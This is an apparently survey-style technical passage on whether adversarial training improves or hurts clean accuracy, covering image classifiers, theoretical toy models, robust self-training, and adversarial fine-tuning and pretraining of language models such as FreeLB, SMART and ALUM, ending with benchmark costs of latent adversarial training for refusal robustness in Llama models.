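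With few images, adversarial training raised clean accuracy. The gain was clear on MNIST and weaker on the two photograph datasets. It shrank as the training set grew, and eventually ordinary training did better. Tsipras and colleagues plotted these crossings without giving figures for them, but they did report clean accuracy on the full datasets. The budgets in this table are L2 lengths:

| Dataset and budgets | Ordinary | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
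|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (0.5, 1.5, 2.5) | 99.31% | 99.41% | 99.24% | 97.79% |
| CIFAR-10 (0.08, 0.31, 1.25) | 92.20% | 91.77% | 88.38% | 75.75% |

On MNIST, the network with the smallest perturbation budget still classified ten more digits correctly than the ordinary network after training on all 60,000 images, so its accuracy curve had not clearly crossed the ordinary one. The network with the largest budget classified 152 fewer digits correctly. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training with 50,000 images lowered accuracy at every budget. The dataset size at which adversarial training stops helping therefore depends on the budget and the kind of image.

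### Why a regularizer should behave this way

A linear classifier shows why the gain should fade as the training set grows. Suppose a pixel is unrelated to the label and its values have a variance of 1. The product of its value and the label (+1 or −1) averages zero over all possible images, but in a sample of n images the average is typically about 1/√n away from zero by chance. Ordinary training gives the pixel some weight because it appears to predict the label in that sample.

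Under a max-norm attack, the rough rule is that a pixel is worth using only if this average exceeds the budget ε. With 400 images, the averages of useless pixels are typically about 0.05 in size, so a budget of 0.1 removes about 95% of those pixels. It also removes pixels with a true average of 0.05, but these are hard to tell from useless ones at this sample size, so removing them does little harm.

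With 40,000 images, the averages of useless pixels are only about 0.005. Ordinary training gives these pixels very little weight, so there is hardly any overfitting left to remove. But the budget of 0.1 still removes the pixels with a true average of 0.05, which are now easy to identify and would have improved the predictions, so adversarial training lowers accuracy.

The fading gain on MNIST is therefore some evidence against the robustness explanation, but it isn't conclusive, because a perturbation budget that is too large could hide a lasting benefit.

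### The opposite pattern on CIFAR-10

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, repeated the experiment on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and got opposite results on the two datasets.

On MNIST, Raghunathan and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on subsets of 120 to 60,000 images, with a max-norm perturbation budget of 0.3. Adversarial training helped most on the smallest subsets. With more images, it reached the same low error as standard training and never did worse. Tsipras and colleagues had found that adversarial training with this budget reduced clean accuracy by almost two points on the full dataset. Raghunathan and colleagues attributed that loss to incomplete convergence. When they changed the random initialization, adversarial training converged faster and the loss disappeared, with no reduction in robust accuracy. Optimization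 failure may therefore explain at least some of the change from helping to hurting on MNIST as the dataset grows.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used subsets of 1,250 to 50,000 images and perturbation budgets of 1 to 4 brightness levels. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy, and the drop was larger on small subsets than on large ones. It sometimes helped slightly with only about 100 images, but all the networks were very inaccurate at that size. This agrees with the weak gain Tsipras and colleagues found with the smallest CIFAR-10 training sets.

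The adversarially trained networks did worse on new images, but not because they underfit. All the networks classified every clean training image correctly, and most of the adversarially trained ones also classified more than 98% of the attacked training images correctly. Neither explanation of the gain predicts that this loss of accuracy should be largest when data are scarce.

The two groups also disagree about what would happen with far more data. The theorem by Tsipras and colleagues describes a conflict between accuracy and robustness that no amount of data can remove. Raghunathan and colleagues took human vision as proof that the two are compatible. They extrapolated their CIFAR-10 curves and expected the loss of accuracy to vanish. But the extrapolation goes beyond the 50,000 images they had, and they did not run it at the standard perturbation limit of 8 levels.

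### A staircase and a straight line

Raghunathan and colleagues constructed a problem with one input to show that adversarial training can hurt even when a perfectly robust and accurate predictor exists. The true function is a staircase that equals 0 near x = 0, 1 near x = 1, and so on. Almost all the data lie exactly at the whole numbers, and a few points lie a small distance ε to either side. An attacker may move a point from the centre of its step to either side, which never changes the correct answer.

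The model is a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, and training penalizes its curvature. Suppose the training points are at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4:

1. Ordinary training has to fit only these five points. A straight line does so with no curvature at all.
2. At x = 7, the line predicts 7, which is correct, although there was no training point there.
3. Adversarial training also has to give the same answer on both sides of each point, so the curve must flatten out five times.
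4. The curve is nearly level when it leaves the last step. At x = 7 it predicts a value close to 4.

The adversarially trained curve fits the steps but misses the overall trend. The straight line is wrong between the whole numbers, but few test points lie there. As the training set grows, it includes the rarer steps, so adversarial training no longer has to extrapolate. In the simulations, adversarial training eventually had the lower clean error because it also learned the correct values beside each whole number.

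The constraint that the attacker adds can do harm even though it is true. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) explains this with a linear model that has three weights. The true weights are (2, 0, 1), and the only training input is (0, 0, 1), with target 1. Ordinary training picks the smallest weights that fit this example, (0, 0, 1), which gets the first weight wrong by 2 and the others right.

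Adding the input (1, 1, 0), with its correct target of 2, forces the first two weights to add up to 2. The smallest weights that fit both inputs are now (1, 1, 1). The error in the first weight has fallen from 2 to 1, but the second weight, which was right, is now wrong by 1. A perturbed copy of the original input can have the same effect. The input (1, 1, −1) also has target 1, and fitting it together with the original input again forces the first two weights to add up to 2.

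Whether the extra example helps depends on how much each input coordinate varies in the test data. If the coordinates are uncorrelated with mean zero, the clean error is the sum of the squared weight errors, each multiplied by the variance of its coordinate. If the first coordinate has variance 1 and the second has variance 10, the clean error is 1 · 2² = 4 with ordinary training and 1 · 1² + 10 · 1² = 11 with the extra example. If both variances were 1, the extra example would reduce the error from 4 to 2. With the first variance fixed at 1, the extra example helps only when the second is below 3.

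Training favors small weights regardless of the variances, so it may correct a mistake that hardly matters by introducing one that matters a lot. In the staircase, for example, it may correct the details of a step but get the overall slope wrong. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that this cannot happen if the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, or if the training and extra examples together determine all the weights. Enough data therefore removes the problem in this linear setting.

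### Robust self-training

The ordinary model in these examples has the large-scale pattern right. Robust self-training uses it as a teacher, together with inputs that nobody has labelled:

1. Train an ordinary model on the labelled examples.
2. Use this model to label the unlabelled inputs.
3. Train a second model adversarially on both sets, using the first model's answers as labels where there are no others.

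In the staircase problem, the straight line gives nearly correct answers for the steps missing from the labelled data. With 1,000 unlabelled points, the second model had about the same clean error as an ordinarily trained one and was more robust.

In the three-weight example, the unlabelled inputs show that the second coordinate varies much more than the first. The second model's first two weights must still add up to 2, but they are now set to keep its predictions close to the ordinary model's on typical inputs. The resulting weights are about (1.82, 0.18, 1), and the clean error is 0.36, compared with 4 for ordinary training and 11 for the version without unlabelled inputs. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, in linear regression with noiseless targets and unlimited unlabelled inputs, robust self-training never has a higher clean error than the ordinary model. The error of robust self-training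 under attack is no higher than its clean error.

They then tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 levels and 500,000 unlabelled images from the internet:

| Training | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | no | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary self-training | yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training (PGD) | yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
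| Consistency penalty only | yes | 83.2% | 56.5% |

Robust self-training reduced the loss of clean accuracy from 7.9 points to 3.4. Compared with ordinary self-training, which is a fairer baseline because it used the same unlabelled images, the loss is 4.6 points. Either way, the loss is smaller but still substantial. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* leaves open in its conclusion whether enough unlabelled data would eliminate it.

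The last row of the table shows results for an extension of virtual adversarial training that used no labels from a teacher. It had the lowest clean accuracy of the five rows, although Miyato and colleagues had improved clean accuracy with a similar penalty when they had few labelled images and tuned the perturbation size. The teacher's labels appear to matter as much here as the additional images.

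The method helped most when labelled data were scarce. Its gain in clean accuracy over plain adversarial training, in percentage points, was about three times as large on the smaller CIFAR-10 subsets as on the larger ones. At small budgets, it even beat ordinary training at every subset size, though ordinary training did not use the unlabelled images in that comparison.

### When more data make the model worse

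In the studies discussed so far, more data reduced either the accuracy gain from adversarial training or the accuracy loss. But Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, found that an adversarially trained model's clean error can rise as its training set grows.

Their simplest case places pairs of points on opposite sides of a horizontal axis, positive ones at height μ and negative ones at height −μ. A classifier draws a line, possibly with steps, and labels everything above it positive. With no training data, the line lies on the axis and gets every point right. If the attacker can move a point by more than 2μ, the distance between the two members of a pair, the classifier can protect a positive training point only by lowering its line below the negative point directly underneath, which it then misclassifies. Each new position in the training set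 adds such an error, so more data always hurt. If the attacker can move points only by less than 2μ, the classifier makes no errors on clean points, however much training data it has.

They also studied a single feature that follows a normal distribution with mean μ for positive examples and −μ for negative ones. The model multiplies the feature by a weight w between −W and W, and its loss is minus the product of the score and the label. If u is the average of feature times label over the training set, adversarial training maximizes

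w · u − ε · |w|

The best weight is W when the sample mean u is above ε, −W when u is below −ε, and 0 in between. If the true mean μ is 1 and the budget ε is 1.5, the model should ignore the feature, and it uses the feature correctly only when the sample overestimates μ enough to push u above 1.5. With a standard deviation of 2, the chance of this is 40% with one example, 16% with sixteen and less than 1% with a hundred. More data therefore make the model more likely to discard a feature that would have helped on clean inputs.

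Min and colleagues also reported an intermediate regime, in which the clean loss falls, rises and falls again as data are added, but their proof contains a mistake. When u lies between 0 and ε, they set the weight to −W, although a weight of 0 gives a lower worst-case loss. With the correct weight, the clean loss in this model falls with every added example for any budget below μ. Their result for budgets above μ still holds.

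Their simulations, not all of which depend on that formula, give better support for an intermediate regime. In one, they trained a classifier with a single threshold to minimize errors under attack, with μ and the standard deviation both set to 1. At budgets between 0.7 and 1, more data first raised the clean error and then lowered it. In a support vector machine with two features, each with a mean of 1, more data lowered the clean loss at a budget of 0.5 but raised it at 0.7. A budget can therefore be harmful before it is large enough to swap the average positive example with the average negative one. All these problems have one or two input features, so we can infer little from these budget thresholds about where the same thing would happen with photographs.

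### Losing robust accuracy as well

Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) showed in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* that, with few examples, adversarial training may not produce the gain in robustness that might make a drop in clean accuracy acceptable.

In their linear problem, the first coordinate is r/2 for one class and −r/2 for the other, so it identifies the class perfectly. The other coordinates are random noise. The attacker can change only the first coordinate, by less than r/2, so the correct class never changes. There are fewer training examples, n, than noise coordinates.

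With so few examples in so many dimensions, a classifier can separate the training set using the noise alone. Let γ be the margin with which it can do this, which is about √(d/n) for d coordinates with noise of variance 1. The classifier with the largest overall margin combines the two sources in the ratio

weight on the signal : weight on the noise = (r/2 − ε) : γ

Adversarial training moves every training example towards the true boundary by ε. This makes the signal look weaker but leaves the noise as it was, so the classifier relies more on noise. Take 1,000 coordinates, 50 examples, a signal of 6 and a budget of 4.5, both in training and at test time. Then γ is about 4.5, and the ratio changes from 6 : 4.5 to 1.5 : 4.5. The resulting error rates are approximately:

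| Training | Clean error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | almost 0% | 2% |
| Adversarial | 2% | 31% |

The adversarially trained classifier's score moves less when the attacker changes the signal, but the classifier makes so many more ordinary mistakes that its error under attack still rises. Clarysse and colleagues proved that both ordinary error and error under attack increase steadily with the training budget in this setting.

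They found the same reversal in image networks. Adversarial training increased the error under the attack used in training when the training set was small, and reduced that error when the set was large. One attack covered a two-by-two-pixel square of a CIFAR-10 image with a black mask. Others darkened or blurred the bird in pictures from Waterbirds, a dataset of birds against different backgrounds. These attacks remove information about the object itself. The experiments do not show that the usual small changes spread over all the pixels have the same effect, and on MNIST, training against such changes clearly helped when there were few examples.

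### Adversarial training can overfit too

Adversarial training on photographs is prone to overfitting, the problem a regularizer is supposed to limit. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a network with a max-norm budget of 8 levels and tested it against ten steps of PGD throughout training. Its test error under attack was 43.2% shortly after they first lowered the learning rate (the size of each weight update) at epoch 100. The error rose to 51.4% by the end of training while the loss on attacked training images kept falling, a pattern they called robust overfitting.

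The network learns to resist strong attacks on the training images, unlike in catastrophic overfitting, but this resistance does not carry over to new images. Early stopping avoids much of the damage. Goodfellow and colleagues had seen no such rise on MNIST.

Robust overfitting makes the experiments on small datasets harder to interpret. Raghunathan and colleagues trained every CIFAR-10 network for 200 epochs, regardless of subset size. If adversarial training starts to overfit sooner when images are scarce, part of the loss in clean accuracy on small subsets could come from training for too long. But the figures from Rice and colleagues are for error under attack, so they don't show how much clean accuracy early stopping would recover.

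### Which small datasets benefit

A second version of the staircase suggests why few examples favour adversarial training on MNIST but not on most CIFAR-10 subsets. Raghunathan and colleagues reduced the height of each step to zero, which made the true function a flat line and the robust predictor also the simplest one. With noisy targets, adversarial training had lower clean error than standard training at every sample size, because a curve that must be level around each training point cannot bend to follow the noise. Without noise, both methods found the flat line from a single example. Adversarial training therefore acted as an ordinary regularizer, and it helped because its constraint matched a simple true function.

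MNIST is probably close to the flat case, because a network can ignore moderate changes in a digit's brightness by applying a threshold to each pixel. A network needs more examples to learn to ignore small changes in a photograph without losing its fine detail, because that takes a more complicated function. Tsipras and colleagues also suggested that insensitivity to small pixel changes may matter less for recognizing photographs.

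Whether adversarial training improves accuracy depends on the kind of perturbation as well as the dataset. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each image, clean accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.0%, even without unlabelled data. Real objects appear at different angles and positions, so learning to handle these changes is useful on test images. A single random rotation and shift gave 95.1%, so choosing the worst of ten was not necessary for the improvement.

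The budget should also depend on the number of examples. Ribeiro and colleagues showed that for linear regression it should shrink as 1/√n, so a hundred times as much data calls for a tenth of the budget. Tsipras and colleagues kept each budget fixed as they added images, which would make adversarial training look worse on large datasets than it would with a smaller budget. But the 1/√n rule cannot explain the results on CIFAR-10 subsets, where a fixed budget did more harm with less data. For those subsets, a smaller budget or additional unlabelled images would be safer than the large budget the linear theory recommends for a small sample.

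## How much does it improve fine-tuned language models?

Adversarial training usually lowers ordinary accuracy on photographs, but for several years it raised accuracy on text. In experiments from 2019, it added up to three and a half points to a language model's score on small datasets and less than half a point on large ones. These gains came during fine-tuning, when a model that has already learned from a large body of text trains further on a smaller dataset for one task. The models had a few hundred million parameters, and larger ones have since replaced them. In work on larger models from 2025 and 2026, researchers mostly use adversarial training to make a model refuse harmful requests, and scores on general benchmarks have fallen more often than they have risen.

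### Perturbing embeddings instead of words

Words can't be changed by small amounts the way a pixel's brightness can. A text classifier receives each word as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in that word's position and a 0 in every other, and no small change to this vector produces another word. Swapping whole words produces real text but can change the correct answer. For example, replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review makes the review itself negative.

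The first layer of a text network turns each word into an embedding, a list of a few hundred numbers that the network learns. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, perturbed these numbers instead of the words. They joined the embeddings of a text into one long vector s and added

r = ε · g / ‖g‖₂

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to s. FGSM moves every coordinate equally far, whereas this perturbation moves the words that affect the loss most by the largest amounts.

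A network could make the perturbation negligible by enlarging its embeddings, much as maxout networks can enlarge their hidden activations. To prevent this, Miyato and colleagues rescaled the embeddings to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They proposed the method only as a regularizer, not as a defence, because a perturbed embedding usually doesn't correspond to any word, and someone who can only submit text can't perturb the embeddings directly.

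They used an LSTM, a type of network that reads a text one word at a time, and first trained it to predict the next word in unlabelled text. The baseline had this pretraining and dropout on the embeddings, and the researchers tuned the dropout rate separately for each method. The test error rates were:

| Dataset | Labelled training texts | Baseline | Adversarial | Virtual adversarial | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
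| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 9,596 | 17.9% | 16.8% | 19.1% | 16.6% |
| RCV1 (news topics) | 15,564 | 7.40% | 7.12% | 7.05% | 6.97% |
| Elec (product reviews) | 24,792 | 6.24% | 5.61% | 5.54% | 5.40% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 7.39% | 6.21% | 5.91% | 6.09% |
| DBpedia (Wikipedia categories) | 560,000 | 0.90% | 0.79% | 0.76% | not reported |

On IMDB, adversarial training corrected 295 of about 1,850 errors. Virtual adversarial training, which also used 50,000 unlabelled reviews, corrected 370. Random perturbations lowered the error rate only to 7.20% with the labelled reviews alone, and to 6.78% with the unlabelled ones added.

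The gain had no simple relation to dataset size. Adversarial training removed an eighth of the errors on DBpedia, which has 560,000 training texts, but only about a twenty-fifth on RCV1, which has 15,564. On Rotten Tomatoes, virtual adversarial training made the classifier worse. The labelled reviews were few and very short, while the unlabelled texts were millions of Amazon reviews. Miyato and colleagues suspected that the penalty on the unlabelled texts had outweighed the ordinary loss, so training favoured stable predictions over correct ones.

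Adversarial training also changed the word embeddings. Pretraining places "good" and "bad" close together because they occur in the same kinds of sentence. "Bad" was the third-nearest word to "good" in the baseline, the sixth with random perturbations, and the 19th with adversarial training. A small shift between two such close vectors could reverse the meaning of a review, so the network learned to separate them. This is an example of the robustness explanation, because the network stopped relying on a similarity that had little to do with the label.

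### Adversarial noise on the predicted word

A model that predicts the next word also has output embeddings, one vector for each word it might predict. It summarizes the text so far as a vector h, scores each word i by the product wᵢ · h, and converts the scores into probabilities. Wang, Gong and Liu (2019), in *Improving Neural Language Modeling via Adversarial Training*, let an adversary move the output embedding of the correct word by up to ε. The worst move has an exact formula:

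δ = −ε · h / ‖h‖

The perturbation lowers the correct word's score by ε·‖h‖. If h has length 5 and ε is 0.1, the score falls by 0.5. A word whose score was 2 higher than its only rival's then drops in probability from 88% to 82%. Since finding the perturbation requires no search, the method adds almost no computation.

The adversary also forces the output embeddings apart. If two words' vectors are less than ε apart, the adversary can move the first word's vector onto the second's, so the first word can't score higher than the second in any context. To predict both words reliably, the model has to place their vectors more than ε apart.

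Wang and colleagues measured perplexity, which expresses how uncertain a model is about the next word. A model that always spread its probability evenly over 50 words would have a perplexity of 50, so lower is better. They added the method to a well-regularized LSTM and then to two improved versions of it. The test perplexities on Penn Treebank, with about 0.9 million training words, and WikiText-2, with about 2 million, were:

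| Baseline | Penn Treebank | With adversarial noise | WikiText-2 | With adversarial noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWD-LSTM | 57.30 | 55.01 | 65.80 | 61.56 |
| With a more flexible output layer | 54.44 | 52.87 | 61.45 | 59.62 |
| With partly shuffled training text as well | 53.92 | 52.20 | 59.98 | 58.95 |

On WikiText-2, the reduction in perplexity shrank from 4.2 to 1.8 and then to 1.0 as the baseline improved. It shrank less on Penn Treebank. The method also lowered a different network's perplexity from 33.0 to 31.6 on WikiText-103, so the gain persisted even with 103 million words of data.

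Results were similar when the size of the noise, ε, was between 0.1% and 1% of the length of the word's vector, but at 5% the model underfitted. Wang and colleagues also added a little Gaussian noise to the input embeddings, fading it out during training, because this made their model converge faster. The baseline scores come from earlier papers whose models were trained without Gaussian noise, so it may account for some of the difference.

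Adversarial training also improved translation by two transformers, the type of network behind nearly all later language models. On a standard English–German test, the smaller transformer's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, rose from 27.30 to 28.43, and the larger one's rose from 28.40 to 29.52.

### The FreeLB algorithm

BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT are transformers from 2018 and 2019 that learned from large bodies of text by filling in hidden words. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, applied adversarial training while fine-tuning them. PGD with K steps needs K forward and backward passes before it can update the weights, and it uses most of those passes only to improve the perturbation. FreeLB, short for "free large-batch", uses each pass twice:

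1. Take a batch of sentences and add a small random perturbation to the embeddings of each.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass. The backward pass gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and, at almost no extra cost, with respect to the perturbation.
3. Add 1/K of the weight gradient to a running total.
4. Move the perturbation a fixed distance along its own gradient, and shrink it if it has become longer than ε.
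5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been K passes, then update the weights once with the total.

Each FreeLB update is the same as one from a batch K times as large, containing K differently perturbed copies of every sentence. An earlier shortcut, FreeAT, updates the weights after every pass, so each perturbation is computed for weights that have changed by the time it is used. FreeLB avoids this but still needs K passes per update, where ordinary fine-tuning needs one. The perturbation on the first pass is random, so with three passes a third of every update comes from randomly perturbed sentences.

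Dropout normally removes different units in each pass, so each update to the perturbation would be computed on a different network. Zhu and colleagues therefore kept the same units switched off for all K passes. Without this change, the score on RTE, one of the tasks below, was 87.14 instead of 88.13.

### FreeLB's scores on GLUE

GLUE is a collection of nine English-language tasks. In RTE and MNLI, for example, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, and in CoLA it decides whether a sentence is grammatical. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, which has about 356 million parameters, on eight of the tasks. The scores below are medians over five random seeds, with standard deviations in parentheses. They come from the development sets, which are held-out examples that researchers use before submitting to the official test.

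| Task | Training examples | Ordinary | FreeLB | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 2,500 | 85.61 (1.7) | 88.13 (1.2) | 2.52 |
| MRPC | 3,700 | 90.69 (0.5) | 91.42 (0.7) | 0.73 |
| STS-B | 7,000 | 92.20 (0.2) | 92.67 (0.08) | 0.47 |
| CoLA | 8,500 | 67.57 (1.3) | 71.12 (0.9) | 3.55 |
| SST-2 | 67,000 | 96.56 (0.3) | 96.79 (0.2) | 0.23 |
| QNLI | 108,000 | 94.7 | 94.98 (0.2) | 0.28 |
| QQP | 364,000 | 92.2 | 92.60 (0.03) | 0.40 |
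| MNLI | 393,000 | 90.2 | 90.61 (0.1) | 0.41 |

The two large gains are on small datasets, as the generic-regularization explanation predicts. FreeLB removed about 18% of the errors on RTE but only 4% on MNLI, so high baseline scores don't fully explain the pattern.

The RTE development set has 277 examples, so 2.5 points is about seven answers. The gain is roughly one and a half times the spread between ordinary runs, so it is plausible but not certain. The CoLA gain is more than two and a half times the spread. For the three largest tasks, Zhu and colleagues compared FreeLB with published scores instead of rerunning the baseline, so differences of 0.3 or 0.4 could partly reflect other training details.

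On the official test, the average GLUE score rose from 88.5 to 88.8. Both scores come from ensembles, which average the predictions of several models, and the FreeLB entry used seven for each task. CoLA improved by 0.2 points, compared with 3.55 on the development set, and RTE improved by 0.5. Ensembling also limits overfitting, so it may have left less for adversarial training to improve. The average test score rose more with single models of the smaller BERT-base, from 78.3 to 79.4. RTE improved from 66.4 to 70.1, though one of the two MRPC scores fell from 88.9 to 88.1.

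The choice of baseline also matters on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. FreeLB raised development accuracy from 77.56% to 78.81%, but a published result for the same model without FreeLB was already 78.43%. On the test set, the published model scored 72.1% and the FreeLB model scored 72.2%.

Zhu and colleagues then tried ALBERT-xxlarge, which was stronger than RoBERTa-large on most GLUE tasks. Measured against each model's published baseline, the gain was smaller for ALBERT on six of the eight tasks, equal on one and larger only on MRPC. On RTE, ALBERT gained 0.7 points and RoBERTa 1.5. On CoLA, ALBERT gained 1.7 and RoBERTa 3.1.

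### SMART and the limit on each update

Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, argued that fine-tuning overfits because a very large model makes aggressive updates to fit a small dataset. Their method has two parts. The first is a smoothness penalty like the one in virtual adversarial training, applied to the embeddings. It adds the KL divergences in both directions, so the order of the two predictions doesn't matter. One gradient step found the perturbation, within a max-norm budget of 0.00001.

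The other part limits how far each update can move the model. It adds

μ · average over x of D(f_new(x), f_old(x))

where D is the same two-way divergence, x stands for the embeddings of a sentence, and f_old and f_new give the label probabilities before and after the update. The limit applies to the predictions and not directly to the weights. Large changes cost disproportionately more than small ones, so the model moves in small steps and keeps more of what it learned in pretraining. In practice, Jiang and colleagues used a moving average of earlier weights for the old model. This second part involves no adversary.

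SMART raised RoBERTa-large's development score from 86.6 to 92.0 on RTE, more than twice FreeLB's gain, and from 90.2 to 91.1 on MNLI. On the official RTE test, though, the single SMART model scored 87.9, below the ordinary RoBERTa ensemble's 88.2.

Jiang and colleagues also removed each part in turn, using BERT-base:

| Training | RTE | QNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.5 | 91.1 | 84.5 |
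| SMART | 71.2 | 91.7 | 85.6 |
| SMART without the adversarial penalty | 70.8 | 91.3 | 84.8 |
| SMART without the limit on updates | 71.2 | 91.6 | 85.4 |

On RTE, the limit on updates gave 7.3 points of the 7.7-point gain without adversarial perturbations, and the adversarial penalty alone gave all 7.7. Two such different methods probably fixed the same problem, which suggests generic regularization, although a poorly tuned baseline could produce the same pattern. On MNLI, where overfitting is a smaller problem, the adversarial penalty alone gave 0.9 points of the 1.1-point gain, while the limit on updates gave 0.3.

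A better starting point reduced the gain on RTE much further. MT-DNN, a BERT model also trained on several related tasks at once, scored 79.1 without SMART and 80.2 when fine-tuned with it, a gain of 1.1 points instead of 7.7.

Jiang and colleagues also varied the amount of training data on SNLI, another task about whether one sentence follows from another. With 549, 5,493, 54,936 and 549,367 examples, their SMART version of MT-DNN beat the ordinary one by 0.6, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 points. The gains were smaller on the larger datasets, as they had been on MNIST.

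### Adversarial pretraining

FreeLB and SMART use adversarial perturbations only in fine-tuning. *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) introduced ALUM, which uses them in pretraining as well. BERT's main pretraining task is to fill in hidden words, and several words often fit the same gap, so treating the original word as the only right answer would make the adversary's target unreliable. ALUM instead penalizes changes in the model's own prediction when the input is perturbed, as virtual adversarial training does.

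Liu and colleagues pretrained BERT-base on Wikipedia for a million steps, adding the adversarial penalty halfway through. They compared it with two ordinary models, one trained for a million steps and the other for 1.6 million. The longer run took about as long as the adversarial one, whose steps are slower. They then fine-tuned all three models without adversarial training. SQuAD tests whether a model can find the answer to a question in a passage, and version 2.0 adds questions that the passage doesn't answer.

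| Pretraining | SQuAD 1.1 | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 1 million steps | 88.5 | 76.5 | 84.5 |
| Ordinary, 1.6 million steps | 89.6 | 77.8 | 85.0 |
| Adversarial in the second half | 90.8 | 80.2 | 85.8 |

Longer ordinary training gave between a third and a half of the improvement, and the adversarial penalty gave the rest. This result is more convincing than most because few papers on adversarial training control for computing time. It doesn't show that the perturbations had to be adversarial, because the experiment didn't include a model trained with random ones.

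RoBERTa had already been pretrained on far more text than BERT, and another 100,000 steps of ordinary pretraining raised RoBERTa-large's MNLI score only from 90.2 to 90.3. The same number of steps with the adversarial penalty raised it to 90.9. RTE and CoLA scores rose by 0.7 and 0.4 points, QQP did not change, and STS-B fell by 0.3. Using SMART for fine-tuning as well raised SNLI test accuracy from 93.0% to 93.4%, so adversarial pretraining and adversarial fine-tuning gave partly separate gains.

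Liu and colleagues offered two hypotheses for why adversarial training might affect accuracy differently on text than on photographs, and left both for later work. The first is that pretraining uses unlabelled data, which also reduced the loss of accuracy in robust self-training on CIFAR-10. The second is that perturbed embeddings may stay closer to real inputs than perturbed pixels do.

### Sixteen examples per class

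If adversarial training helps most on small datasets, it might help even more on tiny ones. In *Embedding Hallucination for Few-Shot Language Fine-tuning*, Jian, Gao and Vosoughi (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with only 16 examples per class and averaged the results over five random splits of the data. Their method trains a second network to generate artificial embeddings for each class and adds them to the training set.

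| Task | Ordinary | FreeLB | SMART | Artificial embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 76.8 | 78.5 | 83.6 | 82.6 |
| CoLA | 36.0 | 31.6 | 34.2 | 39.7 |
| MNLI | 41.6 | 40.8 | 39.1 | 48.0 |
| MNLI, unfamiliar genres | 42.7 | 42.1 | 40.0 | 49.7 |
| QNLI | 55.3 | 58.2 | 55.5 | 60.2 |
| QQP | 59.2 | 62.4 | 56.5 | 64.6 |
| RTE | 52.9 | 52.3 | 49.2 | 53.4 |
| MRPC | 76.3 | 76.8 | 77.1 | 78.7 |

FreeLB helped in four rows and hurt in four. Across the table, it averaged only 0.2 points above ordinary fine-tuning, while SMART averaged 0.7 points below ordinary fine-tuning. Most of these differences are smaller than the spread between splits, which reached 11 points for FreeLB on CoLA. The artificial embeddings raised the average by 4.5 points.

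Jian and colleagues had an interest in their own method's success, and they ran SMART with the default settings that Jiang and colleagues had chosen for much larger datasets. A budget tuned for 16 examples might have done better. But on RTE, where guessing gives about 50% accuracy, the ordinary model had learned almost nothing. Smoothing its predictions could not supply the missing information, whereas new training examples, even artificial ones, might.

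### Current language models

The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still cites FreeLB as improving generalization in most scenarios. That evidence comes from models more than twenty times smaller than Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters and is itself small and no longer new. Research on adversarial training for models with around 8 billion parameters has mostly had a purpose other than improving generalization. Fine-tuning used to teach a model one classification task, but now it often teaches a general assistant to refuse harmful requests even when a user tries to trick it.

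Much of this work uses latent adversarial training, which perturbs a hidden layer instead of the input, as Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa did with images. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) reported in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* that it usually gave better clean performance than adversarial training on inputs or embeddings. Both methods are adversarial training, so this doesn't establish a gain over ordinary fine-tuning. With DeBERTa-v3-large, a text classifier, the advantage was small and appeared mainly in models that balanced clean and robust performance. Elsewhere, embedding perturbations or random latent ones sometimes did better.

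*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) describes how the method works for refusals. The adversary looks for a change to the hidden activations that makes a harmful answer more likely and a harmless one less likely. Training then adjusts the weights to reverse both effects while the change is in place. A separate loss term trains the model on ordinary requests without perturbations, so it keeps its other abilities. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) introduced a version that perturbs embeddings rather than hidden activations.

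*Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on general benchmarks. MMLU has exam questions from many subjects, GSM8K has school mathematics problems, and TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions. MT-Bench rates the quality of a model's answers in conversation. All scores here are out of 100.

| Model and training | MMLU | GSM8K | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA |
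|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 63.0 | 75.4 | 79.4 | 37.0 |
| Latent perturbations | 61.3 | 45.8 | 76.3 | 33.2 |
| Embedding perturbations | 60.5 | 67.7 | 68.6 | 43.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, original | 46.4 | 24.4 | 63.2 | 30.7 |
| Latent perturbations | 43.8 | 7.7 | 18.9 | 28.6 |
| Embedding perturbations | 45.4 | 22.4 | 55.5 | 35.3 |

Scores were lower than the original models' in fourteen of the sixteen comparisons. Models trained with embedding perturbations scored five or six points higher on TruthfulQA but lower on everything else.

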